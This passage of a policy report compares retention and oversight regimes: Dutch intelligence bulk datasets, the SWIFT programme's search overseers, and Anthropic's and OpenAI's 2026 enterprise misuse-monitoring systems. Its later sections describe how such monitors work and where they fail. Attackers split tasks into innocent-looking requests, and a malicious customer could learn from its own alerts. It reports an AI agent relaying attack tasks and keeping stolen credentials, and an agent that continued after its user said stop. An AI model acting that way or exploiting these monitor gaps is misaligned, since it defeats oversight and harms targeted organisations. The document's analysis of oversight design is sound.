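| If nobody acts | Destruction | Destruction |
| Binding check by CTIVD | Complaints department, after a complaint | Oversight department, on each extension; the minister can appeal |

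When the services request another year, they must show that keeping the dataset is necessary, that the intrusion is proportionate, and that no less intrusive means would do. Enforcement is stronger than before because the oversight department doesn't have to wait for a complaint to find an extension unlawful and require the data's destruction. But the limit is weaker, because the services no longer have to assess the data for relevance as soon as possible and can keep a dataset indefinitely if their yearly requests are approved. In the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, Peter Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals also objected that the services could share the data with foreign agencies that have no retention limit.

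The law was also unclear about datasets that the services continually update. If the deadline depended on the age of each record, a dataset whose records are regularly overwritten might never reach it. CTIVD and the services agreed to use the age of the whole dataset, so these datasets also come up for review. An AI company that keeps a rolling 30-day log has the same loophole, because it always holds a month of everyone's conversations even though it deletes each one after 30 days. It could set a date for reviewing the log itself, as well as one for deleting each conversation.

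### What CTIVD found in 2025 and 2026

CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, records that CTIVD completed its oversight of the temporary law's implementation that year. Its detailed findings on bulk datasets followed in June 2026. By then the oversight department had not formally used its binding power, but it had once told a service that it saw grounds to intervene. The service then withdrew its request for an extension and agreed not to keep the data past the original limit. CTIVD took this as proof that the power was essential. One case is limited evidence, but the contrast with 2020, when ministers rejected the same department's advice, supports that view.

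The yearly check does not cover data that the services buy or receive from informants and foreign agencies. This data comes under "general powers", and neither Article 27 nor the temporary law applies to it. The head of the service must review these datasets within 36, 24 or 12 months, with the shortest period for the most intrusive, and CTIVD has no binding say. CTIVD found that some of these reviews were late or had not happened. It also found that the services put these datasets in the restricted classes more often than those obtained with special powers, so the looser rules frequently apply to the more sensitive data. It recommended basing the rules on how intrusive the data is rather than on how a service obtained it.

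As with MI5's deletion failures, the legal deadlines had no effect on some other datasets because nobody had recorded them properly or was managing them. The team that applies the rules relies on staff to report that a new collection might be a bulk dataset, and it never learned of some. Certain departments used bulk datasets to support other work and exempted them from the retention limits. CTIVD found this exemption unlawful, although it thought the restrictions on staff access were a reasonable safeguard. The military service held data with no valid end date, and CTIVD could not establish which datasets it came from. The service destroyed the data during the investigation.

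Deletion was unreliable even when the services knew about the data. Some systems delete data automatically, but others depend on staff to delete it when the retention period ends. The services had no specific policy for destroying bulk datasets on physical media. They also kept raw data about records they had already filtered out and destroyed, and CTIVD considered the retention period for this raw data disproportionately long. Only a few technical staff could access the raw data.

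The access logs showed who had searched which data, but often not whether that person had permission at the time, because the permission rules changed and staff moved between departments. CTIVD did find several cases in which staff could open restricted datasets without authority. The services had discovered and reported most of these cases themselves. An AI company could avoid the gap in the logs by recording, with each entry, the permission that applied at the time.

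CTIVD still judged the law's safeguards adequate and found the main risks in how the services carried them out. The Dutch government (2026) accepted most of CTIVD's 13 recommendations in whole or in part. It rejected a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together, although CTIVD had warned that analysts can combine datasets, which may increase the intrusion. For example, two datasets might each reveal little about the phone company's customers but together show where they live and whom they call.

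A draft bill would replace both the 2017 Act and the temporary law. Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order* (2026) reports that the services want the new law to weaken oversight, and argues that their repeated breaches are a reason to strengthen it.

### Why the limit worked, and how it weakened

The deadline alone led the services to review their bulk datasets before November 2019 and destroy some. Because deletion was the default, the services needed a reason to keep data, rather than an overseer needing a reason to remove it. But the services decided what counted as relevant, so they could exempt the datasets they valued most. They kept those datasets for more than two and a half years after the deadline, until a body with binding power ordered their destruction. That order depended on a complaint from an outside group, which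 had learned enough from CTIVD's published report to make one.

The temporary law permits much of what the services had done unlawfully, because it lets them justify keeping a dataset as a whole. This test is probably more workable for a reference file of five million people, and an independent body can now enforce it every year. But it protects the people in the file less, because nobody has to decide whether there is any reason to keep a particular person's record. A fixed maximum retention period would have given them some protection, even if the services kept finding uses for other records in the file.

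An AI company's equivalent of a relevance finding is a flag that lets it keep a conversation longer than usual. If one flag can cover a whole account, or every conversation in a suspicious cluster, the company can exempt conversations from deletion in bulk, as the Dutch services did with their data. Flagging conversations individually would prevent this. If investigators need the whole cluster, the extension could expire unless someone outside their team renews it.

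## The SWIFT bank-transfer programme: outside overseers who can stop a search

The Dutch oversight body could order the services to destroy data, but the services had already been using it for years. In the US Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, overseers appointed by the European Commission and by SWIFT, the company that supplies the data, read the stated reason for every search and can block the search before the analyst gets a result. Between December 2018 and November 2021, they checked all 29,807 searches and blocked 114.

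### How the Treasury obtains the messages

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. If a firm in Lyon pays a supplier in Istanbul, the banks may exchange a SWIFT message containing both parties' names and account numbers, the amount and the date. Official reviews call SWIFT only "the Designated Provider", but *General information*, a page from Poland's data protection authority (UODO), names it.

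Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury began serving SWIFT with binding orders for messages stored in the United States. SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages on a European and an American server, so the Treasury could obtain records of payments between two European banks. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2006, as Out-Law News recounts. The European Parliament then demanded more transparency, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *EU Parliament demands greater transparency in data exchange with the US*.

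SWIFT redesigned its network, partly because of the privacy complaints. From 1 January 2010 it had separate European and American storage zones. The Treasury could no longer get the European messages from the American server, so the United States needed an agreement with the EU to keep getting them.

Governments signed an interim version on 30 November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over it. Parliament vetoed it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, according to Parltrack. Negotiators revised the text, and both sides signed the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) on 28 June. Parliament accepted this version, which took effect on 1 August.

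### The controls, from request to deletion

About once a month the Treasury sends SWIFT a request for certain types of message from certain regions. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy with supporting documents and checks that the request is as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves, SWIFT must hand over every message in those categories. In the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the Treasury says it takes only 17% of SWIFT's message types. Transfers within the Single Euro Payments Area, the EU's system for ordinary euro payments, are excluded.

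The Treasury stores the messages on a system that isn't connected to any other database. The agreement bans data mining and automated profiling, so analysts can't have software look through the messages for suspicious patterns. They may search only for a particular subject, and only if they already have evidence linking that subject to terrorism or its financing. For example, an analyst looking up a charity's bank account might first have to enter a police report that its treasurer sent money to an armed group. The software rejects any search with no stated link. It also aborts any search that could return more than 10,000 leads, which catches mistakes such as typing "or" instead of "and".

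The ban on data mining also makes the overseers' work possible, because a person can judge the reason for a search about one named subject. An AI company's classifiers scan everyone's conversations, and no overseer could approve those scans one at a time. An overseer could still review the searches that investigators make after a classifier flags a conversation.

Overseers can watch searches live or read the logs afterwards. If an overseer questions a live search, the analyst gets no results until the overseer is satisfied. If an overseer objects later, the Treasury may not use or share what the search found. At the FBI, by contrast, auditors check every search for an American, but only after it has run.

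The Treasury must delete messages within five years of receiving them unless an analyst has "extracted" them by opening them. Software has handled this deletion automatically since January 2018. If the Treasury drops a region or message type from its requests, it also deletes the unopened messages of that kind in a purge every six months. An AI company could adopt the same rule, so that when it stopped logging some kind of data, it also deleted the old copies.

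Finally, teams from both sides periodically review the programme together. The sixth review, published in November 2022, covers the three years to November 2021. The parties planned another for early 2024, but no report of it seems to be public.

### What the overseers stopped

Analysts ran an average of 828 searches a month during the sixth review period, down from 1,115 in the previous one. The pandemic caused part of the fall. Staff had to work from home, and searches in 2020 dropped to less than half the 2019 level.

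| December 2018 – November 2021 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the overseers checked | 29,807 | 100% |
| Searches they queried | 697 | 2.3% |
| Searches they stopped before results appeared | 22 | 0.07% |
| Searches they blocked when reading the logs | 92 | 0.31% |

The Treasury says overseers made most of the 697 queries as routine audits, not because anything looked wrong. The European Commission's main text says the 114 blocked searches used terms that were too broad. But the Treasury's answers, in an annex, attribute only 51% of the blocks to broad terms or to errors such as a misspelt name or two transposed digits in an account number. In the other 49%, about 56 searches, the subject was too far removed from any terrorism. Software might catch some of the typing errors, but it takes a person to judge whether a subject's link to terrorism is too remote.

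Overseers checked most searches as they happened, yet they caught four-fifths of the bad ones, 92 searches, afterwards, perhaps because live checks are quicker and miss more. Analysts may already have seen the results of those 92 searches, though nobody was allowed to use them, but the overseers finished every check within one working day.

A block rate of 0.38% could mean that analysts are careful or that overseers are lenient. Requests from European authorities provide some evidence against leniency. Police forces and Europol asked the Treasury to run searches 508 times, and overseers reviewed each request before any search. In 44 cases, almost 9%, the Treasury could not proceed during the review period because the link to terrorism needed more support. The Commission states in its main text that the Treasury answered all 508, but its detailed figures, 262 requests that produced leads and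 202 that produced nothing, total 464, which is 508 minus the 44.

The joint review is a much weaker check. Its European members examined a random sample of 20 searches and found no violations. But even if one search in ten had broken the rules, a sample of that size would have had about a 12% chance of containing no violations. The Treasury also withheld the classified parts of those files from the reviewers. The assurance that individual searches were proper therefore comes mainly from the overseers.

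### Messages opened for a few seconds

In September 2020 the Treasury found a batch of raw messages from March and April 2015 that it had kept nearly five months past the limit. Staff had accidentally saved the batch while moving data to new storage, as SWIFT's auditors watched. Analysts could not search it, and the Treasury deleted it within a week. The NSA's overdue phone records had also remained after a move between systems. The Treasury reported its lapse promptly, unlike MI5, and now sends the auditors daily notices about the database of raw deliveries.

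Extracted messages are a larger problem because they have no fixed deletion date. The Treasury may keep them for as long as it needs them for a specific investigation or prosecution. Analysts close most of the messages they open within a few seconds, after seeing that they are irrelevant. Those messages still count as extracted, so the five-year rule no longer covers them, even if they record an innocent person's payment.

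The reviewers had no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes such messages, and in three years it had not identified any extracted messages for deletion. They still concluded that the rules on retention and deletion were "satisfactorily implemented", which is hard to reconcile with their findings. The Treasury was developing a way to unmark messages that an analyst had opened but not used, so that the five-year limit would apply to them again.

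Google's rule for Gemini chats seen by a human reviewer has a similar effect. An AI company could avoid this by keeping a conversation on the ordinary deletion schedule, even after an investigator opens it, unless the investigator marks it as relevant.

### Leads without much feedback

The reviewers called the programme "a key and efficient instrument" against terrorism, based on case summaries that included ten classified ones. In one published case, Operation Ring, the data helped Spanish investigators identify people sending money to Islamic State in Syria.

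European authorities received 58,729 leads in three years, but this figure is less informative than it sounds because each lead only summarises one relevant transaction. A single report contained 507 leads. The Treasury received feedback describing significant leads from only 15 of its responses to European requests. Authorities may not use the information as evidence in a trial but may use it to find other evidence, and the Treasury says it could not track how often they do this.

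The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board provides better support. After a review that ended in November 2020, its chairman said the programme "provides significant value for counter-terrorism" and protects privacy appropriately. The board does not approve of every counterterrorism programme, having earlier found almost no value in the NSA's phone records. Its staff still recommended clearer written guidance for analysts and a larger role for privacy experts.

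The case for keeping messages for five years is less complete. The Treasury says it still finds valuable leads in messages nearly five years old, and the Commission concluded in 2013 that a shorter period would mean losing significant information about terrorist groups. A count of useful leads by message age would test this, but the 2022 report does not include one.

The Treasury is also supposed to evaluate at least once a year which data it still needs. It completed only two evaluations in the three-year period and did not submit the one for 2018 until March 2020. The evaluations did have some effect, as the latest recommended dropping three jurisdictions and two message types that had produced little, and adding three jurisdictions because of violent extremists with racial or ethnic motives.

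### Vague requests and bulk transfers

Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, a panel from national data protection authorities, inspected Europol's checks in November 2010. It reported the following March that the written requests were too abstract for Europol to judge whether they met the agreement's conditions. Europol had approved them anyway, relying partly on information that Treasury officials gave its staff orally. The first joint review covered much the same months but was more favourable. According to the European Parliament's summary, the reviewers found the American measures "convincing" and sometimes better than the agreement required.

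The Treasury's later account supports the supervisory body. The Treasury said its early requests named only two terrorists, both al-Qaeda leaders, and that it added more names and evidence after Europol commented. From 2018 to 2021, requests averaged 136 pages. The European Data Protection Supervisor inspected Europol's work in February 2019 and still wanted it to be easier to see what had changed from one month's request to the next.

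Longer documents have not led to refusals. By the time of the 2022 report, Europol had never rejected a request, and it approved 29 of the 33 requests in the period it covered the day after they arrived. One day may be enough when most of the text repeats last month's. But Europol also has a reason to approve requests, because it promotes the programme to national police forces and receives almost half of all leads. The European Commission warned that this cooperation must stay separate from Europol's job of checking requests.

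Even a well-argued request delivers messages in bulk. Critics object that the Treasury receives payment records for huge numbers of people who are not suspected of anything, and that analysts will never open most of those records. The Treasury refuses to publish the volume, arguing that detailed figures, combined with other public information, would reveal which regions and message types it collects, and that terrorists would then avoid them. It has said only that the number of messages rose slightly between 2018 and 2021, mainly because more messages of the requested types passed through SWIFT.

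That argument justifies hiding the regions more than hiding a single yearly total. Without any total, outsiders cannot tell how much the annual trimming achieves. The Treasury also replies that searches open only a small proportion of the data. This reduces the harm, though a breach or a change in the rules could expose the rest.

The EU may build its own system. In a counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the European Commission planned to study an EU-wide system for retrieving financial data, which should be in place by 2030. The system would cover cryptocurrency transfers and the euro payments that the American programme leaves out, and investigators of organised crime would also use it. A system under European control might therefore cover more data and serve a wider purpose than the American one.

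### The vote to suspend the agreement

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had direct access to SWIFT's messages. If so, the agency had bypassed Europol and the overseers, who see only the searches in the Treasury's system. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013), which passed by 280 votes to 254 with 30 abstentions, asked the Commission to suspend the agreement.

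*Suspension of the SWIFT agreement as a result of NSA surveillance*, published by Greens/EFA, also raised older complaints that the agreement did not prevent bulk transfers, that it lacked independent judicial control, and that the Treasury had classified much of the relevant information as "EU Secret". Parliament could not suspend the agreement itself, but it warned that it might reject future agreements.

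Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner responsible, had asked the US authorities for clarification in July, according to the Council of the European Union's *European Parliament plenary session in Strasbourg on 9 October 2013* (2013). The Commission accepted American assurances and kept the agreement in force. In the 2022 review it reported that no US department or agency had collected messages from SWIFT in the EU except as the agreement allowed. The Treasury's written answer confirmed that the 2013 assurances were still valid, but the details it gave covered only the Treasury. An assurance about collection from SWIFT in the EU also does not clearly rule out interception of the messages elsewhere.

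The Treasury runs at least one other financial search channel with much looser conditions. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, investigators can find out where a person banks across the United States. Talking Points Memo explains that they need only submit a search term and certify that the case concerns terrorism or money laundering. Strict oversight of SWIFT searches does not restrain an investigator who can get what he needs through section 314(a).

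### Inspection results that outsiders cannot read

Secrecy rules have restricted the inspectors as well as the public. Members of the 2022 review team had to sign non-disclosure agreements backed by criminal or civil penalties, and could read some documents only at the Treasury. The Treasury also read the report before publication to identify anything classified. The reviewers said that none of this hampered them and that the report included every issue they found.

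The supervisory body's findings were harder to obtain. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked Europol for one of the body's inspection reports, and Europol refused. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, couldn't inspect the report either because the United States would not consent. Some secrecy about current investigations is reasonable, but here the government being inspected could withhold the results from an official whose job was to decide whether the secrecy was justified.

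Individuals can learn very little about their own data. A person can ask, through a national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected her rights, but not whether it holds her data. The Treasury received no such requests in the three years. That could mean few people were worried, or that few knew they could ask.

### What oversight costs, and who pays for it

The European Commission counts three full-time overseers from SWIFT and one from the Commission. The Treasury's answers instead list one full-time and three part-time overseers from SWIFT, the Commission's overseer, and three other full-time contractors who monitor access. On either count, a handful of people handled about 40 searches per working day. The review gives no budget, but the delays are short. Europol's check usually takes a day, and a search is delayed by at most a day.

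This oversight is practical because analysts make so few searches. The overseers also avoid duplicating each other's work, so one person's judgement often decides whether a search goes ahead. An AI company could probably use the same arrangement if its investigators ran a few dozen searches a day, but not if they ran thousands.

SWIFT pays most of the overseers, but this gives them little financial reason to be lenient. The Treasury wants the searches, while SWIFT supplies the data under compulsion and has customers who would prefer it to protect their payment data. The Commission's interests are more mixed, because it defends the programme and European police benefit from it.

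The Treasury has other kinds of influence over the overseers, who need American security clearances, work on its premises and depend on it for the evidence behind each search. Comparing the searches blocked by SWIFT's overseers with those blocked by the Commission's would be a good test of whether either group is too lenient. The Treasury says it can't provide this comparison because it treats a query from any overseer as coming from all of them.

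An AI company both holds the logs and wants to search them. If it hired the overseers itself, they would be more like overseers paid by the Treasury than overseers paid by SWIFT. Business customers have interests more like SWIFT's, so they could jointly appoint and pay someone to watch searches of their data, under a contract that the AI company could not end on its own.

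## Anthropic and OpenAI: monitoring business customers' traffic

SWIFT could insist on its own overseers partly because it held the data that the Treasury wanted. A business that sends its prompts to an AI company usually has no such leverage. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to change this for some large customers. Each now offers a system in which the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and the AI company's software scans them for misuse, but its staff cannot read them. Both systems reduce the number of outsiders who can see a customer's data. They seem much less effective when the attacker is the customer or works through several customers at once.

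### Why the companies want stored traffic

Both companies want to compare requests because an attacker can split a break-in into questions that each look like ordinary research. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes people who repeatedly test a model's safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop, even though nobody intended harm.

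Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a danger to the customers themselves. If a thief steals a company's access key, the thief's requests come from a legitimate account, and a change in that account's usual traffic may be the only sign of the theft. In September 2026, Anthropic reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, an AI agent in that operation handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Software that checked a single session might have detected only one agent doing one small task.

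These examples make a good case for keeping some traffic for some time, but they don't show why the period should be thirty days rather than ten or ninety. Neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks the company found only by comparing requests, or the age of the oldest request that helped detect an attack.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring storage for use of its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models. The first were Claude Mythos 5, open only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with extra safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company added the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

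The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored everyone else's conversations. Such an organisation could turn on storage for only one workspace or stay with older models. On Microsoft's cloud, it needed a separate subscription. If it used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored data stayed with that provider.

Software reviews the stored traffic first, and Anthropic says that none of its staff can read it by default. If the software flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. The software deletes everything else after thirty days. Anthropic describes thirty days as the retention period on one of its pages and as the minimum on the other.

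Anthropic keeps flagged conversations longer, along with anything the law requires it to keep. The pages on Covered Models give no limit for these, but the two-year limit in Anthropic's general business terms presumably applies. If so, Anthropic could keep a bank's confidential memo that was wrongly flagged in November 2026 until November 2028.

Anthropic refers customers to a technical white paper in its Trust Center for details of the threat model and privacy controls. The public help pages don't state how many reviewers there are, how many conversations they read, or how often the software flags something harmless. Those figures would show how much the default ban on human reading protects people in practice.

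### A log of who looked

Eligible organisations can ask Anthropic for a record of every occasion on which its staff viewed their data. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* sets out what each entry contains. The main fields are these:

| Field | What the customer learns |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Whether someone viewed the content, or Anthropic preserved it beyond the normal period |
| Two times | When the access happened, and when Anthropic recorded it |
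| Actor | Always "Anthropic", with no name or email address |
| Department | The team responsible, such as Safeguards |
| Reason code | One of four codes |
| Resource | The identifier of the message |
| Organisation and workspace | Which part of the customer's business the message came from |
| User profile | The profile that created the content, if there was one |
| Log position | The entry's place in a signed record |

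Two of the four reason codes are for viewing content. "Safety review" covers investigations of safety issues or breaches of Anthropic's usage policy, and "incident response" covers incidents affecting the customer. The other two are for preserving content, one during an investigation of a policy violation and the other as evidence for a report of child sexual abuse.

Entries can take up to two business days to appear. The signed record, still in beta, is append-only, meaning that Anthropic can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. A customer can check for itself that a particular entry is in the record and that today's record still contains everything in last month's.

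The message identifier makes the log unusually informative. If a reviewer opens a law firm's message, the firm can match the identifier with its own records, find out that the message concerned a client's merger, and decide whether it has to tell the client. By contrast, the accountant in Ohio would normally never learn that an FBI agent had read her email.

The reason codes are much less useful. An FBI agent has to write down facts showing that a search is likely to find something, and an auditor can disagree. The code "safety review" could cover both a response to a serious biological warning and idle curiosity about a famous customer. Anthropic may record fuller reasons internally, but the customer can't tell from the code whether the reason was a good one.

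Leaving out reviewers' names protects them from harassment or pressure by customers. But it also prevents a customer from noticing that the same person keeps returning to its data, a pattern one would expect from someone like the NSA employee who looked up his ex-girlfriend. Anthropic could solve this by giving each reviewer a fixed pseudonym.

Scans by software create no entry, which is sensible up to a point, since software processes every request and a log of all those scans would be unreadable. Preservation, however, creates an entry even when software starts it. Anthropic states that an empty feed means no human at the company has viewed the customer's content. This is true only of the products that the log covers, and only if every internal tool that can display the content creates an entry, which the FBI's participants filter did not do. The signature shows that nobody has tampered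 with the entries, but not that every view created one. The log also covers views, not searches, so a reviewer who searched many conversations and opened none would apparently leave no entry for the customer to see.

Many products are outside the log:

- all consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro, Max and Ultra);
- Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Work, the Cowork agent and the Claude in Chrome browser tool;
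- the testing playground in Anthropic's developer console, and the parts of the API that store files or process requests in batches;
- Claude on Microsoft Foundry;
- Claude on Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages, for which customers must rely on the cloud provider's own controls.

That leaves mainly the ordinary API, the same API on Amazon's platform, and Claude Code when it uses an API key. A bank can therefore see whether Anthropic's staff have read a prompt sent by the bank's software, but not whether they have read what a bank employee typed into the Claude app. The employee's conversation is at least as likely to contain something personal.

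### What business customers objected to

Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers about its storage rule. Anthropic says most understood why it wanted the data, but many, especially in regulated industries, could not easily accept the rule. A company that lets another vendor store client data may have to notify all its clients, rewrite contracts and check the vendor's security.

Human review was also a problem because many of these businesses must follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. An Anthropic reviewer who opened such a document to check a flag might put the customer in breach of those rules, even if the flag was reasonable. The customers wanted their own staff, who already had the training and clearance, to review these documents.

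Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic for months on an alternative, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Anthropic also faced pressure from a competitor. On 19 August, ten weeks after the storage rule took effect, OpenAI previewed a way to monitor traffic while preserving zero data retention. The company said in its announcement that some recent models had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the data themselves.

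CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented this as a response to complaints from businesses. "Drops" is too strong for the permanent arrangement, because the monitoring still needs stored traffic. "Softens" is closer, as in Bonifacic's (2026) *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

Until the new system was ready, though, Anthropic dropped the requirement for some customers, offering eligible organisations zero data retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications. It kept its enforcement systems and real-time classifiers, which check requests as they arrive, running on this traffic, and reserved the right to withdraw the offer in response to misuse. But in June, Anthropic had called such classifiers insufficient.

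Perhaps the company judged that large, known businesses using the models internally were unlikely to attack anyone. That is reasonable, but it does not account for stolen access keys, which Anthropic had cited as a reason for monitoring these customers. The exception was probably made partly because the risk during those months was tolerable and partly because Anthropic accepted a gap in its safeguards to keep its customers.

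### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a thief steals an access key from an insurance company and uses Claude to prepare attacks on other firms. If the insurer has turned on all the options, its prompts and Claude's outputs go into its own cloud storage, encrypted with a key it controls. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.

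When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or outputs. The insurer's security team can collect the alert from the company's storage or through an API, and feed it into the software that handles the company's other security warnings. The team then looks up the conversations, realises that no employee wrote them, and cancels the key.

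Pogorelec reports that Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy once the data is in the customer's storage, and that they can process it only with automated systems. They do not train models or classifiers on it. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

A customer has to opt in to each of these protections. It can store the data itself, use its own encryption key, and ask for fully automated review, or choose only some of these. A business that moved its storage but did not choose automated review would not exclude Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store the data and to move it in and out.

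A customer-managed key gives the customer some control. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and that the cloud provider logs each operation Anthropic performs with it. The log does not show each time data is read, because the software holds keys in memory for short periods and can decrypt several items after one logged operation.

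Holding the encryption key also doesn't always let a customer control who can read its data. When Anthropic stores the traffic and decides to preserve an item for an investigation, it re-encrypts that item so that the customer's key no longer controls access. The customer gets an entry in its log but can no longer block Anthropic from reading the item. This makes sense for evidence of a serious crime, which a guilty customer could otherwise make unreadable. It also means that "under your own keys" has an exception, and Anthropic decides when to use it.

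Anthropic had aimed to release the new system broadly in the autumn. On 24 November, Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported that the first customers had it, and Pogorelec described it the next day as a public beta. It worked on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft Foundry was due later.

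### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also leaves the content in the customer's storage, but seems to keep less of it. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the technology consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's instructions to customers. If a classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule picks it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage. They expire after thirty days, and the customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy of the records.

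Storing only the conversations a classifier refers, plus a sample, is better for privacy than storing everything, since most harmless conversations never enter the record. It may also be worse at finding the attacks that justified the system. If each request in an attack looks innocent, the classifier may refer none of them, and the sample may include only one or two. How well the system works depends on the size of the sample and how readily the classifier refers a slightly odd request. Anthropic's rolling window seems to avoid this weakness, but it stores many more innocent conversations.

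When the software finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can choose to send OpenAI the conversations.

| | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the store | A rolling window of traffic | Interactions that a classifier or a sampling rule selected |
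| Where | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this | The customer's cloud account |
| Who investigates alerts | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the AI company's staff see | No content, if the customer chooses automated review | Category and severity |
| Position in early December 2026 | Public beta; Microsoft Foundry to follow | Phased rollout to approved API customers |

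OpenAI had promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. According to Convective, the rollout began on 22 September. OpenAI did publish the white paper, and by late November its developer documentation referred customers to one of the paper's appendices. The documentation listed the system as one of several data controls, all of which need OpenAI's approval. Customers also have to set up the storage and meet other technical requirements.

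Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that the scheme does not cover consumers on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro versions of ChatGPT.

### What "zero" leaves out

Zero data retention has never meant that a company stores nothing in any circumstances. Both companies attach exceptions, some of them broad.

Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report, and keeps any image that its classifier flags so that a person can review it. Zero data retention does not cover features that cannot work without storage, including stored conversations, uploaded files, fine-tuning (further training a model on a customer's own examples) and OpenAI's hosted agents. If a customer connects a model to an outside tool, the tool's owner has its own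 rules about the data it receives.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models and replace it with one of two alternatives. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted records on its own systems, and no person reads them unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before it applies either one.

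Anthropic's standard agreement allows it to store inputs and outputs where needed to comply with the law or "combat misuse". It keeps the results of its safety classifiers even when it doesn't store the inputs and outputs. Those results don't include the conversations, but a record that an account triggered a biological-weapons classifier nine times in a week is still sensitive information about whoever used the account.

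The exception for combating misuse has no obvious limit as worded, so the customer has to trust Anthropic to interpret it narrowly. OpenAI's terms are more precise about when it can start reading. The difference matters because the Dutch services also began with a strict rule and a broad category of data that could be exempted from it.

### If the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is a victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its API key, if an employee is using Claude to plan a fraud, or if an agent has broken into an internal database without anyone asking it to. The bank can find the employee, question him and look at his other activity, none of which Anthropic could do.

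Alerting the customer works badly when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. A front company set up to run cyberattacks would receive the alert about its own attack and could ignore it. It might also benefit, because each alert would show which patterns the software catches. A smaller version of the problem arises if the wrongdoer is on the security team that reads the alerts. A customer could guard against that by sending them to a second department, such as its compliance office.

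OpenAI can still respond, because it receives its own signal and can suspend the account. It can see repeated severe cyber alerts from an account without reading the conversations. If it wants more evidence, it can impose Safety Retention, but it gives written notice first, and a competent attacker would then stop or move to another account. The attacker would still hold the records stored before the notice and could delete them in breach of the agreement, though OpenAI's index should make it possible to detect the deletion.

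Anthropic is less clear about whether it receives any signal itself. Its announcement describes flags going directly to customers, whose people "take it from there", and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. If it receives nothing, the only obstacle to a malicious customer is the software that screens individual requests and can block some of them. If it does receive a signal, it should tell customers what the signal contains, as OpenAI has done.

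Anthropic may be relying on its choice of customers. Both companies approve each organisation before offering it these arrangements, and a front company is less likely to be approved than Mastercard or Wells Fargo. But approval happens only at the start, and it will become less useful as more customers join. Anthropic also plans to support products that other companies build on Claude. The wrongdoer would then often be a user of the product, and the product's maker could review the alerts without investigating itself. This is better than having a customer review its own conduct, provided the maker is willing to lose a paying user.

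### Correcting a wrong flag

A person who reads a flagged conversation can often see at once that the software was wrong to flag it. Anthropic accepts that human review still helps in this way, even as automated review improves. Both new systems leave human review to the customer.

Suppose a hospital laboratory is studying a dangerous bacterium, and its questions to a model trigger an alert. As Anthropic describes its system, the hospital's security team reads the conversations, asks the researchers about them and closes the case. This clears up the false alarm quickly, and nobody outside the hospital sees unpublished research, but outsiders also can't tell whether the team looked carefully.

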